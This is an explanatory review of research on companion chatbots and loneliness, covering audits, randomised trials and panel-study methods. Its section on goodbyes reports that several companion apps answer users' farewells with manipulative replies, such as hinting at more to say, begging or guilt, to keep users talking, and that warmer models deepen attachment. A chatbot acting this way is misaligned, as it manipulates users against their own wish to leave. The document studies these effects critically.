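Conversation records have limits too. They can show that someone mentioned being lonely, but not whether they felt lonelier than a month earlier or cancelled dinner with a friend to keep talking to the chatbot. Phang and colleagues also note that their classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag long conversations, which could make heavy users seem more emotional than they are. The conversations date from late 2024, so the share of emotional use may have changed since.

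### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Records of heavy use can also mislead because a long conversation may reflect the app's behaviour as much as the user's wishes. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined what happens when users try to leave. Users said goodbye, rather than just closing the app, in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of the longest ones.

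GPT-4o played the user in the audit. In 200 conversations on each of six apps, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye. Two people judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative, for instance by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
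| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five apps was 37%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, had no such replies, so a companion app can evidently be built without them. The audit doesn't show whether the other companies intended them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a character may cling to the user because it was written to be possessive. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

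The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra time, in seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
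| Hinted that she had one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 |
| Grabbed the user's arm and refused to let them go | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Complained that the user was leaving already | 43 | 1.0 |
| Begged the user to stay because she needed them | 42 | 0.9 |

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that the replies prolong conversations. The hint worked mainly by making people curious, while the other replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Neither greater enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect, though guilt might matter more to someone who has known a companion for months. Among a sample of those who replied, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% did so politely or otherwise softened their reply, as they might with a person.

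In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15. The two conversation lengths are too similar to test whether a real bond makes manipulation more effective.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app. Begging and physical restraint raised these ratings from 46 out of 100 to 70 or more. The hint left them unchanged, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. The reply that kept people longest was therefore among those least likely to drive them away, so a company has little commercial reason to remove it.

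An extra minute with an unfamiliar chatbot is far from emotional dependence, and De Freitas and colleagues did not measure loneliness or follow anyone after the session. But if an app keeps users longer every evening when they try to leave, the extra time will add up, and a researcher reading their records could mistake it for attachment.

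## Testing mood and loneliness over days and weeks

When researchers randomly assign people to talk to a companion chatbot, loneliness doesn't determine who uses one. In experiments lasting from 15 minutes to three weeks, people often feel less lonely right after a conversation. None of the experiments below found that people who used a chatbot were less lonely than a control group once the effect of their latest conversation had worn off.

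### A single conversation

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to rate their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after 15 minutes of one activity. Some talked with a friendly companion built on GPT-3, an older language model. Others chatted online with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without a device.

| Activity | People | Loneliness at the start | Change |
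|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | −6.8 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about 0.25 SD in the chatbot group. Loneliness scores were 11.7 points better with the chatbot than with sitting alone, which made people lonelier, but only 3.7 points better than with watching YouTube and no better than with talking to a person.

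Because the groups were small, only the chatbot's advantage over sitting alone is clear. The paper's figures imply a 95% interval of about −1 to 8 points for its advantage over YouTube, so there may be no advantage. For the comparison with a stranger, the interval is about −7 to 6 points, so the chatbot could be noticeably worse or better.

A larger experiment with 1,381 people tested what makes a chatbot comforting. Participants talked for 15 minutes with a caring companion, a helpful but unemotional assistant, or a chatbot that could only handle grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. All three used GPT-4. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and barely changed with the limited chatbot.

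De Freitas and colleagues attribute most of the companion's advantage to "feeling heard", the sense that a listener understands and respects what one says. On a 100-point scale, people rated this at 71 for the companion, 25 for the assistant and 12 for the limited chatbot. In the statistical analysis, feeling heard explained at least twice as much of the companion's advantage as the chatbot's competence did. Because people were randomly assigned to chatbots, the study shows that the caring design reduced loneliness. It cannot confirm that feeling heard was the reason, because people rated loneliness and feeling heard at the same time, and a pleasant conversation could have improved both ratings.

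The researchers also checked whether asking about loneliness before the conversation had produced the effect. They asked 713 people only afterward, and those who had talked with the companion were still 11 points less lonely than those who had used the limited chatbot. According to *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, distraction and talking about oneself do not fully explain the benefit either.

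### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues then had people talk with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version used GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. The main analysis covered the 314 people in the chatbot group and 362 in the control group who completed all seven days.

Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, a fall of 0.20 SD. The largest drop came on the first day, and the drops on later days were similar to one another. This is good evidence that the relief does not depend on novelty alone.

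However, the relief had mostly gone by the next day. The chatbot group was less lonely than the control group just after chatting, but before each chat its average loneliness score was almost the same as the control group's, which was about 36, judging by the reported difference. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week in both groups, at least as fast among people who never talked to the chatbot. De Freitas later described the benefit as "acute rather than durable relief".

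Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports that lonelier people gained the most. This is encouraging, but unusually high loneliness ratings tend to fall on their own, so the fairest test would compare the lonelier chatbot users with equally lonely people in the control group.

### Two weeks with a chatbot, a student or a journal

Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, tested whether texting a chatbot has benefits that outlast the conversation. They randomly assigned 296 first-semester students at a Canadian university to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. One group texted Sam, a chatbot instructed to act like an ideal supportive friend. Another group texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year student, and the control group wrote one sentence in a journal. Everyone completed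 the UCLA Loneliness Scale before the study and again on day 15.

Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, according to UBC's account of the study, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. However, students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the journal.

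Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, so a lack of warmth does not explain why it fell short. But students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a person. Li suggests that people feel less lonely when they can give care as well as receive it. That is plausible, but the experiment did not vary whether students had a chance to give care.

The human partners also had advantages besides being human. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the pairs met briefly in person before they started texting, and that a third of them exchanged contact details at the end. A fellow student can also invite someone to a party or a study group. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for introducing new students to each other, but weaker evidence that a message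 from a person comforts more than the same message from a chatbot.

Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, which left limited room for improvement, although a human partner still made a difference. With about 100 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD in either direction. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author, thinks AI companions might still help more isolated people, such as some elderly adults.

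### Three weeks with Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days. The 155 people who finished did their task on an average of 6.6 days a week, which the researchers checked with screenshots.

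The groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in social health, a score that covers friendships, belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others. Each group had fewer than 80 people, too few to rule out small benefits or harms.

One difference did appear after one week and again after two, when the chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. It had disappeared by day 21. Chatting may have made people more eager to see their friends or left them feeling short of support, but the questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

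Guingrich and Graziano argue that the chatbot's effect depends on how humanlike it seems, which the average doesn't show. People who wanted more social connection at the start were more likely to see Replika as having feelings, consciousness and other human qualities. Those who saw it that way also reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52), mostly for the better.

The evidence that seeing a chatbot as human changes a person's social life is weak. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a larger social impact, but their social health scores were no different. The researchers did not randomly assign anyone to a more or less humanlike chatbot. Even among people who played word games, those who attributed more of a mind to the games reported a larger impact on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33), so some people may give high ratings to whatever they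 are asked about.

Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. Only 22% of the chatbot group had kept using Replika at all, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games. In the week after the study of Sam, students were more than twice as likely to keep texting a human partner as to keep texting Sam, according to Metko.

These results count against the idea that companion chatbots make most people who try them dependent. They are weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion, who are probably more drawn to it than people paid to test one. Six of the 65 people in the Replika group were still using the app when they answered the follow-up. If only a small share of users become dependent, a study of this size could include a few of them without showing any average effect.

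### What a comparison can answer

Companion chatbots did better than sitting in silence, about as well as writing a one-sentence journal or playing word games, and worse than texting a fellow student for two weeks. These results are compatible because the comparisons test different things. The first tests whether a chatbot is better than doing nothing for 15 minutes, and the last tests whether it can replace a new acquaintance.

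Whether a chatbot harms someone by displacing human contact depends on what that person would otherwise have done with the time. If Dana, the invented user from earlier, would have spent the evening watching videos alone, the YouTube group is the closest match. If a new student would have had dinner with the people down the hall, the group with a human partner is a closer match. The same chatbot could therefore help Dana a little and leave the student worse off.

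A tie can also be hard to interpret, because Sam and the journal may both have had no effect on loneliness, or both may have helped slightly. Li and colleagues would have needed another group, which used neither, to tell these possibilities apart.

### Four weeks without a control group

In *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 176 students talk for four weeks with Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. UNIST, the Korean university where the lead author studies, announced in a press release that loneliness had fallen by 15% and social anxiety by 18%. The study had no comparison group, so these changes can't be confidently attributed to the chatbot.

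The paper reports much smaller changes. Average loneliness fell 5.6%, from 27.97 to 26.39 (0.14 SD), and social anxiety fell 8.3%, from 25.3 to 23.2. More resilient students also benefited more, according to the press release, but in the paper they were slightly lonelier at the end, other things being equal.

Percentages are a poor way to report such results because they depend on where the scale starts. The Korean loneliness scores evidently start at 0, but many researchers score the same 20 questions on a scale that starts at 20. Starting at 20 would add 20 points to both averages and shrink the fall to 3.3% without any change in people's answers.

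The chatbot may not have caused even the smaller fall. The students started out lonelier than Korean students in an earlier study (27.97 compared with 21.46), so some were probably in an unusually lonely spell that would have passed anyway. The study also ran in September and October, when students may have been settling into a new term. Repeated questioning can lower scores too. In the week-long American experiment, loneliness in the control group, which only answered questions, fell 11% in three days, from 37.1 on day 2 to 33.1 on day 5.

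The Korean students' other answers make repeated questioning a credible explanation. They reported both weaker negative feelings and weaker positive feelings over the four weeks, as one would expect if people gave milder answers each time. Depression, general anxiety and stress did not change detectably.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they needed a control group. Without one, the study could miss a harm as easily as overstate a benefit. If students who never used the chatbot became much less lonely that autumn, Luda Lee may have slowed its users' recovery.

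### Why relief may not add up

Suppose Dana rates her loneliness at 40 every evening before a chat and 34 afterward. After two weeks she has felt better 14 times, but her loneliness before each chat is still 40. If each chat had instead left a lasting improvement of one point, she would begin the fifteenth evening at 26. Researchers who questioned her only after chats would find relief in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers can also measure loneliness before each chat, or on a day without one, and compare it with a control group's.

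Relief could fade because the conversation changes Dana's mood, but she still has nobody to eat dinner with. A general loneliness scale measures how often she lacks companionship, not how she feels after a kind message. A fellow student can become a friend, but a chatbot changes a person's score only if they count it as company.

Relief from loneliness might prolong it, because loneliness pushes people to look for company. If an evening chat removes that push, a user may put off calling a friend. The people who used Replika wanted more social connection after one and two weeks, which is some evidence against this idea, but wanting company is different from arranging to see someone. Over a longer period, the result may be worse. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that in a 28-day trial with 12,365 French adults, those who chatted with AI became lonelier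 than the control group.

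## Randomising people to a month or more of conversations

The French result differs from the results of three other large trials in which people talked to chatbots for at least four weeks. Fang and colleagues detected no effect of the chatbot's voice or of the topic. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment grew while mental health changed little, and a team testing an app designed for wellbeing found that its users became less lonely. The trials compared different things, so most of these results could be true at once.

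### Voice and topic

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT over four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They compared the groups' loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

Neither voice nor topic had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. With only about 330 people using each voice, the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.1 SD.

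People who chose to talk to ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever version they used. The trial did not randomly assign the amount of use, so this is only a correlation. Suppose Dana, the invented user from earlier, quarrels with her sister in the second week, then talks to ChatGPT every night and ends the month lonelier. The quarrel could explain both her heavier use and her increased loneliness. Adjusting for how lonely she was at the start wouldn't remove this problem, because the quarrel came later.

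Fang and colleagues drew different conclusions in the first version of the paper, from March 2025. They reported that voice chatbots initially seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. They also reported that personal topics slightly increased loneliness and tended to lower dependence, while non-personal topics were linked to greater dependence among heavy users. In the revised version, they instead emphasise that the assigned conditions had no significant effects.

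The revised conclusion is the safer one. Several of the March findings compared conditions at a given level of use, which reintroduces selection bias because the people who become heavy users of a voice may differ from those who become heavy users of text. The number of tests also left room for false positives. Comparing two voices with text and two topics with open-ended conversation, on four outcomes, takes 16 tests, and checking whether each difference varies with use adds another 16. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two of the 32 would look significant even if voice and topic had no effect.

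### A dial for warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to give people measured doses of what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, claiming to have lived experience and gradually confiding in the user. Telling a model to be warm is unreliable for this because users can tell it to stop, and "fairly warm" isn't a fixed amount.

They used a steering vector. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, which it uses to predict the next word. With about 10,000 training prompts, the researchers found a pattern in those numbers that makes replies more relationship-seeking. They could add or subtract any amount of this pattern. At a setting of 0, the model (Llama-3.1-70B) behaves as usual. At +1 it is very warm, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A check with 297 people confirmed that warmth rose steadily with the setting and that the replies stayed coherent.

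The trial randomly assigned each of its 2,028 participants to one of five settings, and they talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomised whether they discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model could draw on their earlier conversations. A further 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. Few people dropped out of either group, with 89% of the first and 87% of the second finishing the study.

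Memory made little difference to most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed it. This is some evidence against the idea that chatbots are hard to give up because they remember the user.

### Less enjoyment, more attachment

The table compares the warm settings (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0), in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm compared with cold | Change during the month |
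|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Warm fell 0.17 per session, cold rose 0.19 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 per week overall |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Fell 1.7 per week overall |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Not tracked weekly |

People found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Companies often train models on people's reactions to a single exchange. Kirk and colleagues argue that this training overestimates how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run.

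By contrast, sadness at the end of conversations, the researchers' core measure of attachment, increased under every setting, and slightly faster under the warm ones. However, most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Some of it may therefore reflect sadness about losing access rather than attachment that grew over the month.

Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. After a month of conversations, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked with it once. The researchers had not randomly assigned people to one session or a month, but politeness is unlikely to explain the difference, since it should affect both groups.

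As the weeks went on, people enjoyed the conversations less and felt less understood. Those who talked to warm models had no better social lives at the end of the month than those who talked to cold ones. On average, this pattern looks more like early dependence than a maturing friendship, though the changes were only a few points on a 100-point scale.

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of +0.5. At +1, the warmest setting, people liked the model less, perhaps because so much emotion from a machine made them uncomfortable. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 would sit at about +0.28 on this scale. If these results hold, a company that made such a model somewhat warmer would increase both its appeal and users' attachment to it.

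### One more person in every 23

Averages can hide a minority who respond badly, so Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their wanting of it rose or fell. Both rose in 45% of people and fell in 18%. In 14%, liking rose but wanting didn't. The remaining 23% wanted the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependence may be forming.

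This last pattern was more common with the warm models. The researchers' figures imply that about 21% of people with a cold model showed it, compared with a little over 25% of people with a warm one, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. They expressed this as a number needed to harm of 23, which means that for every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, about one more would show the pattern. The number is 1 divided by the difference in risk (1 ÷ 0.043).

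For warm models, a number needed to harm of 23 means that among 23 users, about six would show the pattern, compared with about five if they had used a cold model. It does not mean that one warm-model user in 23 became dependent. Talking about emotions instead of politics also had a number needed to harm of 23. For warm models and emotional topics together, the number was 11, so their combined effect was about twice as large as either effect alone.

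"Harm" is a strong word for this combination of rising and falling ratings, since the researchers did not test whether these people had lost control of their use or suffered for it. The warm models also started out more engaging, which left more room for enjoyment to fall, and falling enjoyment is half of the definition of harm.

The figure of 23 is also imprecise. The researchers tested only for an increase in risk, and the result barely passes the more usual test, which allows for a change in either direction. A 95% interval would run from about one extra person in 11 to almost none. The evidence for the combined effect is considerably stronger.

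### Mental health and beliefs after a month

Warm models lifted people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold ones during a conversation, though this advantage shrank over the month. They had no detectable lasting effect on emotional or social health. The difference in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was 0.00 SD (interval −0.05 to 0.05). The difference in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection, was 0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average harms from warmth over four weeks.

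The topic of conversation had a slightly larger effect. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than those who discussed politics (interval −0.11 to −0.01). The average person in the emotional group had better emotional health than about 48% of the political group, compared with the 50% expected if there were no effect.

To find out which topic was responsible for that gap, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with people who had talked to the AI only once. Emotional health was about the same after a month of emotional talk (a difference of 0.01 SD) and 0.09 SD better after a month of political talk. The interval printed beside the second figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is so lopsided that one of the numbers is probably a misprint. The researchers suggest that people who had emotional conversations missed a benefit they could have had from talking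 about something else.

That reading depends on the one-session group being a fair comparison, but people were not randomly assigned to it. Taking part in a daily study, with its routine and regular questions about mood, could by itself improve emotional health by 0.09 SD, whatever people discuss. In that case, the political conversations had no effect, and the emotional ones cancelled most of the improvement. The data fit this explanation as well as the researchers' own.

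Some beliefs changed more than health did. After a month, people with warm models were 11 points more inclined to say AI seems conscious and 5 points more inclined to believe it is conscious or has feelings. Most still thought it was not conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on the second belief, so changing it may require repeated exposure.

This is one of the few trials to measure belief change and attachment in the same people over weeks. But the belief it measured is a special case, because the warm models' warmth came partly from claims of lived experience, and participants may simply have given some credence to what they read every day. The trial doesn't show that attachment would make people believe a chatbot about their family or their health.

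### Daily personal conversations or life as usual

A trial can test whether talking to AI makes people lonelier than not talking to it only if the control group is free not to talk to it. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI for 28 days. The other half, the control group, carried on as usual.

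The instructions in the trial's *Questionnaire* allowed people to use any AI tool, such as ChatGPT or Claude, and to talk for any length of time about their day, feelings, goals or worries. The researchers never saw the conversations. Participants kept their own record of the days on which they had talked, and received a bonus for finishing the study. Members of the control group also noted any day on which they discussed personal matters with an AI, so both groups kept a diary.

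The request substantially increased personal use of AI. After four weeks, the group that received it was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate more dinners alone. According to Osmonbekov, they also spent less time in person with friends and family, though they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. This is the clearest evidence so far that chatbot conversations people enjoy can leave them worse off.

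In the plan they wrote before the trial, Fréget and colleagues described two ways the conversations could help and two ways they could hurt. A chatbot might help people put worries into words, or make them more willing to see others. It might also encourage people to go over their problems without resolving them (rumination), or become a convenient substitute for company. The results fit the harmful possibilities. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a conversation with AI might sometimes reinforce a grievance and leave someone a little less inclined to call a friend or go out for dinner.

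The abstract describes the effects as "consistently adverse" but gives no figures for their size. They could be very small, because the researchers designed the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of only 0.06 SD. Few people would notice an effect that small in themselves, but it could still matter for public health if it reached hundreds of millions of people.

### The effect of being asked

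The main estimate in the French trial is an intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being asked to talk to an AI, whether or not people did. The researchers compare everyone they asked with everyone they didn't.

Comparing only the participants who followed instructions with the control group would bring back the selection that random assignment had removed. People who keep up a daily task for 28 days probably differ from those who give up after three. They may be more conscientious, or have less to do in the evenings.

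However, an intention-to-treat effect understates how the conversations affect the people who have them. Suppose researchers ask 100 people to talk to a chatbot every day. Of these, 25 would have done so anyway, 35 never do, and 40 start because of the request. Only those 40 behave differently than they would have in the control group. If loneliness across all 100 is 0.05 SD higher than in the control group, the whole difference must come from the 40, so the effect among them is 0.05 ÷ 0.40 = 0.125 SD.

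This calculation assumes that the request had no effect on the other 60. But someone who is asked to confide in a chatbot and keeps putting it off might feel guilty, or start to dwell on having nobody else to confide in.

The calculation also requires an accurate figure for how many people complied. In the French trial, participants reported their own compliance and had a reason to overstate it. Overstated compliance makes the conversations look less harmful than they are. If only 20 of the 100 people had really started talking to a chatbot, the effect among them would be 0.25 SD instead of 0.125.

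The 25 people who would have talked to a chatbot anyway contribute nothing to the estimate, because people like them behave the same way in both groups. They include anyone who already has an AI companion. The French trial therefore measures the effect on people who start personal conversations because researchers asked them to, and could miss both benefits and harms for established users.

### Doubts about the French result

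Participants knew which group they were in, and they rated their own loneliness. Someone who thinks talking to a machine is a bit sad might feel lonelier after doing it for a month, or might report more loneliness without feeling it.

The order of the questions could have made this worse. At the start of the trial, people rated their life satisfaction and loneliness before answering anything about AI. At the end, the questions about AI came first. People who had used it reported how often they had turned to it for emotional support, and how often for friendly conversation when nobody else was available, before they rated their loneliness. More people in the AI group would therefore have been thinking about times without company when they gave that rating.

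The number of dinners eaten alone is harder to explain in this way, because people would have to misremember their week. *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire* (Prati and Senik, 2026) found in three waves of a French survey that the number of meals people shared was strongly correlated with life satisfaction, happiness, depression and loneliness. This correlation doesn't prove that eating more dinners alone makes people unhappy, but a rise in solitary dinners makes it less likely that the AI group's greater loneliness came only from how people answered.

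Even if the harm is real, AI may not be its cause. The researchers asked only one group to spend time every day on their feelings and concerns. Writing in a paper diary might have encouraged the same rumination. In the two-week Canadian study, texting a chatbot reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal. A third group in the French study, writing about personal matters without AI, would have allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of daily self-examination.

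Dropout can also distort the results when effects are this small. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose 20% of participants, which matters little if both groups lose the same kinds of people. But suppose 85% of the control group finished and only 80% of the AI group did. The extra dropouts might be the people the chatbot had made most miserable, which would hide harm, or people who felt fine and got bored, which would exaggerate it.

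The researchers planned to check for this with Lee bounds, which trim the group that kept more of its members. In this example, they would remove the loneliest 6% of the control group who finished and recalculate the effect, then repeat this with the least lonely 6% instead. Each trim would move the control group's average by about 0.12 SD, more than enough to hide or reverse an effect of 0.05 SD. The trial therefore depends on the two groups dropping out at nearly the same rate, as they did in a pilot study with 1,000 people.

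The results of a trial that took AI away are consistent with this. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group. Participants used AI mostly for practical tasks, so part of the harm in France may also have come from chatbot use displacing social interaction, whatever the conversations were about.

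### An app that sends people elsewhere

The trial with the most favourable results of the four tested Flourish, an app whose chatbot, Sunnie, acts as a wellbeing coach. Users report how they feel, chat briefly with Sunnie and get a suggested activity, such as paying someone a compliment, writing in a journal or taking a walk. The designers wanted the app to encourage contact with other people.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) randomised 486 students at three American colleges to get the app for six weeks or join a waiting list. The researchers asked the first group to use it at least twice a week. On average they used it on 3.5 days a week, though for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week in total.

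By the sixth week, students with the app scored 0.33 SD higher for positive feelings than those on the waiting list. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among those with the app, who also gained more in resilience and sense of belonging. Mindfulness and general flourishing declined in the waiting-list group and held steady in the app group. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress. Like the French researchers, Cachia and colleagues analysed everyone they had assigned to the app, however little they used it.

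The evidence for these benefits is weaker than the list suggests. The main analysis tested whether the groups changed differently over time on eleven measures, and eight of the tests favoured the app. Those eight had p-values between 0.013 and 0.040. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the app had no effect. None of the eight would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for running eleven tests. The week-six difference in positive feelings is more convincing, with a p-value of 0.002.

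Students on a waiting list know that they are missing out, and those with an app may expect it to help. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that, without a control group using some other app, they can't rule out that this affected the results. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board. De Freitas, a third author, advises the company and owns shares in it. He also led the audit of companion apps' replies to goodbyes, in which Flourish did best. The authors who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest. The findings may still be right, but an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on them.

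### Why the results differ

The four trials differ in several ways at once.

| Trial | Comparison | Chatbot | Topic | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Other versions of the same chatbot | ChatGPT | Personal, non-personal or open | 981 people |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warmer or colder versions, and one session | Llama with adjusted warmth | Emotional or political | British adults matching the census |
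| Fréget and colleagues | Life as usual | Any AI tool | Personal | French adults from an online panel |
| Cachia and colleagues | Waiting list | Wellbeing app | Feelings and activities | American students |

The French trial and the two that found no effect on loneliness probably differ mostly because they compared different things. If all chatbots made people slightly lonelier by the same amount, a trial comparing warm and cold versions would find no difference. Fang and colleagues could have found no difference between voices for the same reason.

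The British one-session group is a closer match for the French control group, and when it is used as the comparison, the two trials seem to conflict. In the British trial, emotional health was no worse after a month of emotional conversations than after a single one. But the interval for that difference runs from −0.04 to 0.07 SD, so a very small harm is possible. The French trial was large enough that a harm of about 0.04 SD could be statistically significant. If the French effects are much larger than that, the two trials disagree, and the French one deserves more weight because its researchers randomly assigned people to the groups they compared.

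Differences between the products could explain why students with Flourish became less lonely and French adults lonelier. A general-purpose chatbot will discuss a bad day for as long as the user likes, while Flourish soon suggests doing something else. The students also used their app for only a few minutes a week, so it was unlikely to displace time with other people. The topic may also have contributed, since the French participants had to talk about their own lives every day, and in Britain emotional conversations left people slightly worse off than political ones.

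The participants also had different opportunities to find company. A student whose chatbot suggests talking to someone can find people down the corridor, but a 50-year-old who works from home may have nobody nearby. The French researchers included people who had never used AI and gave them a short video on how to use it. For these people, a daily conversation with a chatbot was a new chore, which could affect them quite differently from a habit they had chosen.

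The Flourish and French trials differed in product, amount of use and participants, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most. None of the four teams specifically recruited people who wanted a companion or followed participants long enough to see whether a small change in loneliness grows, levels off or disappears.

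## Following the same users for a year

None of the trials that measured loneliness lasted longer than six weeks, but many people keep a companion chatbot for years. To study longer periods, researchers run panel studies, in which they survey the same people two or more times and let them use chatbots as they like. Selection remains a problem because researchers don't assign chatbot use at random. But a panel study can show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, which a single survey can't.

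### Two equations for two directions

Suppose researchers question Dana, the invented user from earlier, and a thousand other people in January and again in May. The usual way to analyse such data is a cross-lagged panel model, which consists of two equations:

- Loneliness in May = *a* × loneliness in January + *b* × chatbot use in January + other causes
- Chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × loneliness in January + other causes

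The researchers express every score in standard deviations and find the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* that best fit the data. The values of *a* and *c* are usually large, because people who are lonely in January are mostly still lonely in May, and regular users mostly keep using the chatbots.

The relevant coefficients here are the cross-lagged ones, *b* and *d*. If two people were equally lonely in January but one used chatbots 1 SD more than the other, a *b* of 0.05 means that the heavier user will on average be 0.05 SD lonelier in May. We would expect a positive *b* if chatbots make people lonelier and a positive *d* if loneliness leads people to chatbots, and both can happen at once.

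### How stable differences imitate an effect

Two people with the same loneliness score in January may differ in how lonely they usually are. Suppose Dana and Tom, another invented user, both score 7 on the three-question loneliness scale. Dana scores 7 in most months, while Tom usually scores 4 and has had a bad January. By May, Tom will probably be back near 4 and Dana will still be near 7. If people who are usually lonely tend to be heavy chatbot users, the model will show that heavy users were lonelier in May than light users with the same January score, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

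This error can be as large as the effects researchers report. Suppose that half the variation in loneliness and in chatbot use comes from stable differences between people, and the other half from random ups and downs. Suppose also that people's usual loneliness and usual use are correlated at 0.3, but neither affects the other. The model would give a value of about 0.08 for both *b* and *d*. *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024) treats values from 0.07 to 0.12 in such models as medium-sized effects. The results would therefore wrongly suggest that loneliness leads to chatbot use and that chatbot use leads to more loneliness.

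A more careful version, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, estimates a separate usual level for each person and applies the two equations to departures from that level. It tests whether Dana is lonelier than usual in May if she used her chatbot more than usual in January. Personality, upbringing and anything else that stays constant can't distort the result, because the model compares Dana with herself. It needs at least three surveys, because two can't separate a person's usual level from a temporary change.

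Causes that change over time, such as a quarrel or the loss of a job, can still bias the estimates from this version of the model. The model can also miss real harm. If a user's companion made her lonelier two years ago and she has stayed that way, the added loneliness is now part of her usual level of loneliness.

### Four surveys in four countries

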